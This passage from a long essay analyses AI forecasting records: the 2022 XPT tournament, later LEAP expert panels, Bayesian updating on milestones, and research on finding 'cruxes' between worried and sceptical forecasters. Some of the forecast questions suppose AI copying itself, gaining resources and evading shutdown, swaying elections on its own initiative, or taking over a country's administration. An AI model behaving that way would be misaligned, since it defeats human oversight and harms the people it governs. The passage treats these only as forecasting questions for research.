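| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts also forecast poorly, putting less than 50% on every one of these results. Their average was 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters. Their probability for Olympiad gold was about the same as the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

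The last column is a likelihood ratio, the measure Christiano used to give Yudkowsky credit for the Olympiad result. After the MATH result alone, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should trust the experts' view of AI progress 2.3 times as much as the other group's. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would raise that observer's confidence in the experts from 50% to more than 98%.

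Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the four results were independent, but they were linked in the same way as Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* describes the same problem with a set of the site's questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm a certain type of mpox. If the disease spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be no. Fifteen correct answers there would be much less impressive than fifteen correct answers on unrelated subjects.

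Multiplying the probabilities of the four results, as if they were independent, gives joint probabilities of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Superforecasters should have rejected the first figure as too low, because one surprising AI result makes others more likely. At the other extreme, suppose an Olympiad gold always came with the three high test scores. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The ratio falls to 3.7 to 1, and our observer ends up about 79% confident in the experts instead of 98%. The right ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, probably much closer to 3.7.

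A modest difference of opinion can also produce ratios like these. If both groups' uncertainty about each result followed bell curves of the same width, the table's figures would put the experts' central forecasts between a half and four-fifths of a standard deviation ahead of the superforecasters'. When an outcome lies far out in the tail of both curves, a small shift in the centre changes its probability by a large factor.

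Still, the errors are all in the same direction, and they occur where one would have expected the superforecasters to be weakest. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written before these results came in, warned that evidence of superforecasters' skill on technical questions was limited.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the average

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the XPT beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

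One reason is that the experts were too optimistic about technology outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

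The results fit the idea that specialists expect rapid progress in whatever field they work in at least as well as they fit special insight among the AI experts. Specialists with that habit would have forecast language models well and hydrogen badly. The results also fit the idea that superforecasters expect slow change everywhere. Neither habit led to better forecasts on average across these subjects.

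The other reason is that an average over all 38 questions can hide a real difference on the four about AI. If we treat those four results as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score on them was about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. The gap between the groups is big, but if they had tied on the other 34 questions, their averages over all 38 would differ by only 0.025. Many of the other questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and almost everyone scores well on those. A forecaster who gives such an event 1% scores 0.0001, and one who gives it 5% scores 0.0025.

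Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. But the typical individual participant did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions involved events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

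That is a reason to be careful about what scores on the 38 questions measure. A rule of predicting no change would have put AI test scores at their 2022 level, so it must have done very badly on the questions that turned out to matter most here. It made up for this by being right about everything that stayed the same.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over the individuals, enough to lift a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, which doesn't happen when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the participants did on AI.

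### Accuracy and fear

The organisers had hoped that the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 had also been the most or least worried about 2100, that would have been some reason to give their long-run forecasts more weight. The institute sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each long-run risk. It also found that the correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

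The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried. If this was because they were wiser, we might expect participants who forecast real events accurately to have given low estimates too, but they didn't. This lends some support to the other explanation, that their views were typical.

How strong a link could the study have missed? The usual standard is a test that wrongly reports a link 5% of the time when there is none, and finds a real one 80% of the time. With *n* people, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is about

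tanh(2.8/√(*n* − 3)),

where tanh is a function that leaves small numbers almost unchanged. A somewhat smaller correlation can still reach statistical significance if the study happens to observe it. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* puts the rule of thumb at 70% of the minimum detectable effect, and the figures below agree.

| People in the comparison | Smallest correlation reliably detected | Smallest observed correlation that is significant |
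|---|---|---|
| 169 (everyone) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 111 (those who finished, on the reported dropout rates) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 30 (roughly the AI experts) | 0.49 | 0.36 |

With a correlation of 0.21, a forecaster one standard deviation more accurate than average would typically be about a fifth of a standard deviation above or below average in worry. That is a weak link, so the study had a good chance of detecting any much stronger one, provided it measured skill well.

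The study probably didn't measure skill very well, because luck can strongly affect accuracy scores on 38 questions, several of them closely related. If half the variation in those scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.21, right at the edge of what the study could reliably detect. A true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, and the study would miss it more often than not. Among the AI experts alone, it could have detected only a very strong correlation.

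Combining subjects in one score may also have hidden a link between participants' accuracy on AI and their views on extinction. A participant who was right to expect fast AI progress and wrong to expect cheap hydrogen ends up with a middling score, whatever she thinks about extinction. Scoring people only on AI would avoid this, but it would leave far fewer questions, so luck would affect the scores even more.

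The institute says short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run views are most credible, which seems right. The results undermine claims that accurate forecasters are generally calm about AI or generally alarmed, but the test was too weak to show that forecasting skill and worry about AI are unrelated.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP has different members and questions from the XPT, so its figures show what similar groups think now but not whether the 2022 participants changed their minds.

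But LEAP has begun to ask the same people the same question twice. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute could compare 264 experts and superforecasters with their own answers from nine months earlier:

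- The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.
- The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.
- The public, whom the institute tracked separately, went from 7.18 to 7.25.

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact shrank by about half over nine months of news, from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of argument in 2022 hadn't brought the two groups together on extinction, but the comparison is loose because the question about AI's impact is much less contentious. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

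On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Asked when most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 2060 for AGI, but the two dates aren't directly comparable, because the XPT question relied on Bostrom's opinion and the 2047 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel gives to no such agreement this century.

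### Whether forecasts still trail

LEAP's forecasts have already underestimated AI progress at least once, as the XPT's 2022 forecasts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute itself compared this underestimate with the XPT's.

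A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look smaller. The problem set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose by only two.

The forecasts for task length are a better test because they don't depend on 15 problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added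 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had made more than 80% of the rise that the median expert forecast by the end of the year.

The experts' longer-range answers also seem to assume a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, tasks of 8 hours would come within reach by about the autumn of 2027. The median expert's date for 8 hours was 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, but forecasters in the XPT who departed from the existing trend did no better, on average, than someone who simply extended it would have.

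Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different group's predictions for five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, and on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It was fairly close on tests of computer use and of fixing software, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch's analysis suggests that some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they focused on the test's difficulty instead of extending its existing trend. It also suggests that many expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores, a reason that has little to do with AI's abilities.

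Since 2022, forecasts have missed by a little on most tests and by what looked like a decade on Olympiad gold. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel is still far more cautious than the industry, with the great majority of forecasts falling far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so many experts expect much more or much less than the median.

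According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AI systems placed second and fifth. An analysis by the institute that July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

### What the panels say about catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked conditional questions about an AI-caused catastrophe, which it defined much as the XPT had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities if AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant and if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

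| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The AI experts in the XPT gave 12% for 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, which is more than LEAP's experts gave even in the rapid case. So although AI has progressed faster than either group predicted, LEAP's experts are not more worried than the XPT's were. We can't conclude that experts have become less worried, because the XPT recruited partly from organisations that study existential risk.

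Superforecasters give higher odds of less extreme harm than experts do, which reverses the usual order. The median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gives 62%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. That works out at about 15–18%, so there is likely to be some evidence about this forecast by then.

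One of the panel's questions also shows how much exact wording matters. The median forecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Most people would call that a restriction, but it didn't count because the question covered only first releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

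The institute had earlier made its own mistake in reporting LEAP's first survey. Respondents read descriptions of three possible speeds of AI progress and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute's report presented these estimates as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Suppose a respondent was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 70% something slower. She would see no chance of a majority for "rapid", but the report would have given her probability for it as 30%. The institute revised the report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

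### Questions due in 2030

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The most direct test of AI progress among them is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Both groups thought the second outcome much more likely, so the question will probably reveal very little about which group was right. The answer also depends on one philosopher's judgement, and participants found it hard to predict. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates on this question shrank by 42%, while the spread of experts' estimates roughly tripled.

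Other questions have answers that don't depend on opinion, including US spending on computing research, the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. If AI has started to replace workers on a large scale, some of these numbers should change. The climate questions will show whether forecasters were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture over a longer period. Participants also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, and the institute will track any use of nuclear weapons that causes heavy casualties.

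Participants still have something to gain from these answers, because *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes accuracy prizes for the 2024 questions and separate ones for the 2030 questions. The institute also plans to retest whether accuracy is linked to worry, this time using forecasts made five to eight years ahead.

That test will still include at most 169 people, but more questions will reduce the role of luck in each person's score. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores now, doubling the number of equally informative questions would cut its share to a third. The smallest true correlation between skill and worry that the study could reliably detect would then fall from about 0.30 to about 0.26.

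## What early results can say about a later catastrophe

Many people who follow AI are deciding whom to trust before 2030. They reason that the people who warned about AI were right about how fast it would improve, when almost everybody else was wrong, and so are probably right about the danger.

In 2015, Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference, found much of it absorbed by AI risk, and wrote a Vox article worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was leading the movement astray. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says that he made an "extremely, extremely obvious" error and that he now trusts the people he met there far more than he did. He points out that Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which many readers thought wild, projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, and that companies are on track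 to spend $650–700 billion. He also discloses that he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

### From progress to danger

The argument needs four premises:

1. The people who gave warnings also made definite forecasts of AI progress, and these were more accurate than other people's.
2. Their accuracy came from understanding AI, not from luck or a habit of expecting fast change in everything.
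3. The same understanding produced their forecasts of danger.
4. People who were just as right about progress don't mostly think that AI is safe.

The evidence for greater accuracy is decent. The AI results of the 2022 tournament favoured the experts, though Matthews chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out. He mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts are some reason to suspect general optimism about technology. Enthusiasts who expect AI to make everybody rich also forecast fast progress, so a correct forecast of progress can't distinguish them from people who expect disaster.

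The most important premise is that understanding AI's progress helps people judge its danger, and Matthews doesn't assert it. He says his mistake was closing his mind to the idea that AI might be hugely important, not failing to accept a particular estimate of the risk. His view has changed only modestly. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual growth outright, and now he is extremely sceptical of it.

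Even if all four premises are true, they support less than the argument suggests. Suppose an observer trusts the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equally, so she averages their figures for AI extinction by 2100 (3% and 0.38%) and gets 1.7%. The four AI results favoured the experts by between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1. If she applies those odds in full to the question of extinction, her estimate rises to between 2.4% and just under 3.0%. It can't go above 3%, the experts' figure. Someone who wants to justify a figure of 20% has to show that people who gave 20% were right about progress and did better than those who gave 3%.

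### A milestone that alarms both sides

An observer can also use a milestone to update her own estimate of the danger, without deciding whom to trust. Using Bayes' rule, she converts her probability of a catastrophe into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio (the probability of the milestone if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if none is), and converts the result back into a probability.

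If a milestone would arrive by 2030 in 60% of the futures that end in human extinction from AI by 2100 and in 20% of the others, its arrival has a likelihood ratio of 3. The experts' 3% probability of extinction is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.093, or a probability of 8.5%. The same calculation raises the superforecasters' probability from 0.38% to 1.1%.

Both groups become more worried, but the experts' estimate is still 7.5 times the superforecasters', down from 7.9 times, and the gap has grown from 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A second, independent milestone of the same kind would raise the superforecasters to 3.3%, about where the experts began, and the experts to 22%. If the first milestone failed to arrive, the experts would instead fall to 1.5% and the superforecasters to 0.19%. Anyone who would be more worried if a milestone arrived must, to be consistent,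 be somewhat less worried if it didn't.

All of this assumes that the two sides agree about what the milestone means. The table shows what happens when they don't.

| How much likelier each group thinks the milestone is if catastrophe is coming | Experts, from 3% | Superforecasters, from 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 3 times | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Experts say 3 times, superforecasters say no likelier | 8.5% | 0.38% |
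| Experts say 1.125 times (90% against 80%), superforecasters say 10 times (60% against 6%) | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Where the superforecasters see no connection between the milestone and a later catastrophe, one result raises the experts' risk estimate to 22 times theirs, and each side can reasonably feel that it has taken the evidence seriously. The two groups' estimates meet only in the bottom row, where the experts expected the milestone anyway and learn little from it, while the superforecasters had thought it would hardly ever happen in a safe world.

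Most benchmark results probably belong nearer the middle row. A sceptic who studies AI, commenting at Astral Codex Ten on both job automation and extinction, described his sense that it is much easier to get most of the way to something than all the way. Someone who thinks like that would see another passed exam as progress on the easier part.

### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

He was one of the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, which ran in April and May 2023 and looked for questions like those in the bottom row. The institute calls these cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main one. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 participants were people the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy,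 which funded the project, had recommended or approved this worried group.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each person spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view.

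The main question covered extinction and also any collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their figures, but three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

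The worried group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. Disagreement about whether people in remote places would survive therefore doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the lists mostly matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first claim on the worried group's list, that humanity's survival would need many things to go right. This omission is fairly important, since the sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction would need many things to go wrong.

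#### What would change their minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for hour-long forecasts, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. They then measured how much each person expected the answer to change her estimate of the risk, weighting each possible answer by how likely she thought it was. A question about an event that would alarm her therefore scores low if she thinks the event is almost impossible.

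These are some of the questions that mattered most to one group or the other. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not add up the way one person's forecasts would.

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
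| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
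| AI has changed or heavily influenced a democratic election on its own initiative | 2%, 0.3% | 20%, 21% | 1%, 0.10% |

The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together, but its expected effect was very small. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The medians in the table suggest why. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk tenfold and leave the worried group's roughly unchanged, so the ratio between the two estimates would be much smaller, but they would still be 24 points apart.

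A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect any question to move her much, however good it is. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate above 1%, that possibility alone would put her current estimate above 0.1%.

A strong crux is still possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so by 2030 they would nearly agree about extinction. The real participants disagreed both about what would happen by 2030 and about what it would mean for the risk of extinction.

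Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest that something surprising had come to light. Taking that into account is sensible for any one person, but if most superforecasters wait for the median superforecaster to move, the median may respond slowly to evidence that would have moved each of them alone.

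Several popular milestones were worthless as cruxes for the median member of each group. They included US growth averaging 4% a year to 2030, a law requiring tests before an AI system's release, and AI writing review articles and hit apps by itself. Whether growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070 was the most informative question for the worried group but almost irrelevant to the sceptics.

The worried group gave conflicting answers about how their risk estimates would change if, by 2030, AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In the ten-minute version, the group's median risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the hour-long version, it was 17% if it happened and 23% if it didn't. The wording changed a little, and perhaps with more time people thought about how governments would respond to such a disaster. Either way, if we can't tell whether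 mass deaths would raise or lower the estimates of people worried about AI, we should be careful about saying how a benchmark score should change them.

#### What has resolved

Very few of these questions can have resolved against the worried group so far, because most can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. For the METR question to resolve "yes", somebody would have to conclude that AI systems can do all three things outside the laboratory, and the parties could easily disagree about that. For example, starting spare copies of a program on rented machines and breaking into secured computing clusters might both count as replication, though the second is far harder.

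One question was whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, which would have reassured both sides. Such a fall now looks very unlikely because the spending Matthews describes is rising, though that could change before 2030. By then the institute will know which side forecast the decade better. Its researchers leave open how much that should affect trust in the forecasts for 2100.

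#### A thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

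This makes the sceptics seem further from Sankar, who calls the whole danger a fantasy, than their 0.12% suggests. Several of them said they considered their own figures alarmingly high. But the institute changed the period and the harms counted at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the extra centuries and how much from counting misery as well as death.

If the sceptics differ mainly over timing, unexpectedly fast progress should worry them a good deal. Yet their median risk estimate was 0.12% whether or not AI met the project's coding milestone by 2030, and it was only 0.21% if AI could write AI, compared with 0.10% if it couldn't. Either they thought those milestones were only a tiny step towards catastrophe, or they hadn't connected their two sets of answers.

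The failure to converge also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who had worked with their opponents in other disputes. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Growing better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to find better cruxes than the obvious milestones. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and then for an event that would change that probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. That event became a branch, and the interviewer could then ask what would matter next if it happened. The result is a tree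 of linked questions with a probability at each fork.

The team wrote 75 questions from these interviews. Eight skilled forecasters, most of them official superforecasters, judged how likely each event was and how it would change their views. The team then compared 13 of the questions with the 10 AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

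On a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether extinction will happen, the best question scored 6.3%. It was whether AI will have caused large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response. The best question that would be settled by 2030 scored 3.6%. It was whether AI systems will have taken over a country's administration in a harmful way, for example by stopping 5% of adults from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. The top question from the platforms scored 0.28%.

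Even questions nine times as informative as the popular ones capture only a small share of what there is to know. The best questions are informative largely because they describe something close to the catastrophe itself. A "yes" would be frightening, but most forecasters expect a "no", which will tell them little. The method is also expensive, and its results are noisy because they come from only eight people, sceptical as a group, who answered quickly about very unlikely events. The experts preferred questions about whether developers had managed to align AI.

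Trees do have one advantage that most bets and ordinary forecasts lack, which is that they commit a person in advance to how much a result will change her estimate. Christiano made this kind of commitment before the Olympiad. McCaslin and colleagues want to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. If someone promised to triple her estimate after a certain event and then finds a reason not to, observers learn that she didn't update as promised, which neither her credence nor her accuracy could show them.

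### Where the starting numbers come from

In the simplest Bayesian example, the two sides respond identically to the evidence and disagree only because they started with different beliefs. The whole argument about AI can seem to work this way, with weak arguments and conclusions that depend on starting beliefs. A writer in the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes policy conversations that stall until somebody explains an entire worldview, and he sets out his own assumptions to save time. Aumann's theorem also applies only to people who start from identical beliefs, an assumption that *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic.

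The two groups in the 2023 project had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether that last difference is a difference in worldview at all. One suggested that anybody who predicts a break with history needs a long argument, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another agreed but didn't think this excused the failure to persuade, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought an argument that doesn't persuade a group with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. He said he would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters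 had raised their estimate to 1–2%.

A similar dispute over economic growth suggests that starting beliefs don't fully explain such disagreements. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts technologists who expect huge effects within decades or years with economists whose papers predict that output will be 4% higher by 2040. He traces most of the split to a claim about "weak links", the production bottlenecks that hold back growth even when AI makes everything around them cheap. People can collect evidence on whether economies work this way.

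The 2023 figures show a similar pattern for extinction. If the alignment researchers changed their minds, the worried group's estimate of the risk would fall to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while the sceptics' estimate would stay the same. If the groups differed only in their starting estimates, a given result would multiply both groups' odds by about the same amount. They also disagree about what counts as evidence, and more results of the ordinary kind won't resolve that.

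### Whether survival counts

Each year without a catastrophe seems to favour the sceptics, and how much depends on the probability that the person giving the warning had assigned to disaster by that date. If one forecaster gave extinction by that date probability *a* and another gave it *b*, survival multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster's view by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).

- The XPT's AI experts put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, so survival to 2030 will favour the superforecasters by 1.0002 to 1.
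- The 2023 project's final medians for 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Survival for the rest of the century would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.
- Colbourn gave himself about an even chance of never having to repay Grilo at the end of 2027. If he is alive to pay, the odds will move 2 to 1 towards Grilo.

Survival can be evidence about a forecast, despite the objection that nobody could have observed the alternative. Suppose two surgeons gave a patient a 50% and a 99% chance of waking up. If she wakes, she has some reason to trust the more optimistic surgeon, even though she could not have observed her own death. This kind of evidence can only favor the more optimistic forecast.

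A better objection is that survival is weak evidence about a danger that hasn't yet been present. Yudkowsky's central claim is about what a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would do, and a year without such an AI doesn't test it. The same objection applies to believers who want credit for the absence of a disaster. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a defender of AI safety work conceded that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could yet have prevented one.

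Humanity's survival is stronger evidence against a later catastrophe once powerful AI exists. One worried participant in the 2023 project said he would lower his risk estimate to perhaps 25% if humanity lived through a year of 15% economic growth, because superhuman AI would then almost certainly exist and not have killed everyone. A sceptic in the same discussion thought such growth might be a bad sign, since AI could have become influential faster than anyone had learned to control it.

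Disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test than extinction, because either side can lose. If AI did kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, that would favour the XPT's experts over its superforecasters by 5.6 to 1, since the experts put the probability at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%. Smaller incidents would be much weaker evidence for the experts. Superforecasters now give a higher probability than experts do to an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so the first such event would hardly favour the experts.

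Survival can weaken a warning only if the warning is about the near future. Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" covered a single year. If that year is normal, it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.25 towards someone who gave his scenario no chance. If he repeated the forecast every year for five years and each year was normal, the total shift would be a factor of about 3.

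## How bets and forecasts can be used to look credible

It can take years for events to show whether someone was right about AI. Until then, people often judge her by whether she was willing to bet or enter a tournament, so she benefits from appearing to take a risk. By Spence's separating condition, that appearance is uninformative if a pretender could easily have done the same thing. People were finding easy ways to appear to take risks long before anyone argued about AI.

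### Bets and prizes outside AI

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, offered in the journal *Scientific Opinion* to bet £500 (roughly £62,000 today) that nobody could show him a convex canal, railway or lake. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had developed the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, took the bet. Wallace recalls in his autobiography that he first asked the geologist Charles Lyell, who told him to accept because it might "stop these foolish people".

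Hampden proposed running the test on the Old Bedford canal in Norfolk, which is straight for six miles between two bridges. Wallace put a telescope on one bridge, a black band on the other and a disc on a pole halfway between them, all at the same height above the water. Through the telescope, the disc would cover the band if the water was flat, but appear about five feet above it if the water curved as expected on a globe of the accepted size. Both sides approved a diagram of the two possible views before the test.

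The disc stood well above the band. Hampden's referee, who had written a book defending the flat Earth, signed a sketch of the view as accurate but said it proved nothing because the telescope had no cross-hair. Hampden declined to look. The umpire, who edited the sporting paper *The Field*, awarded Wallace the money.

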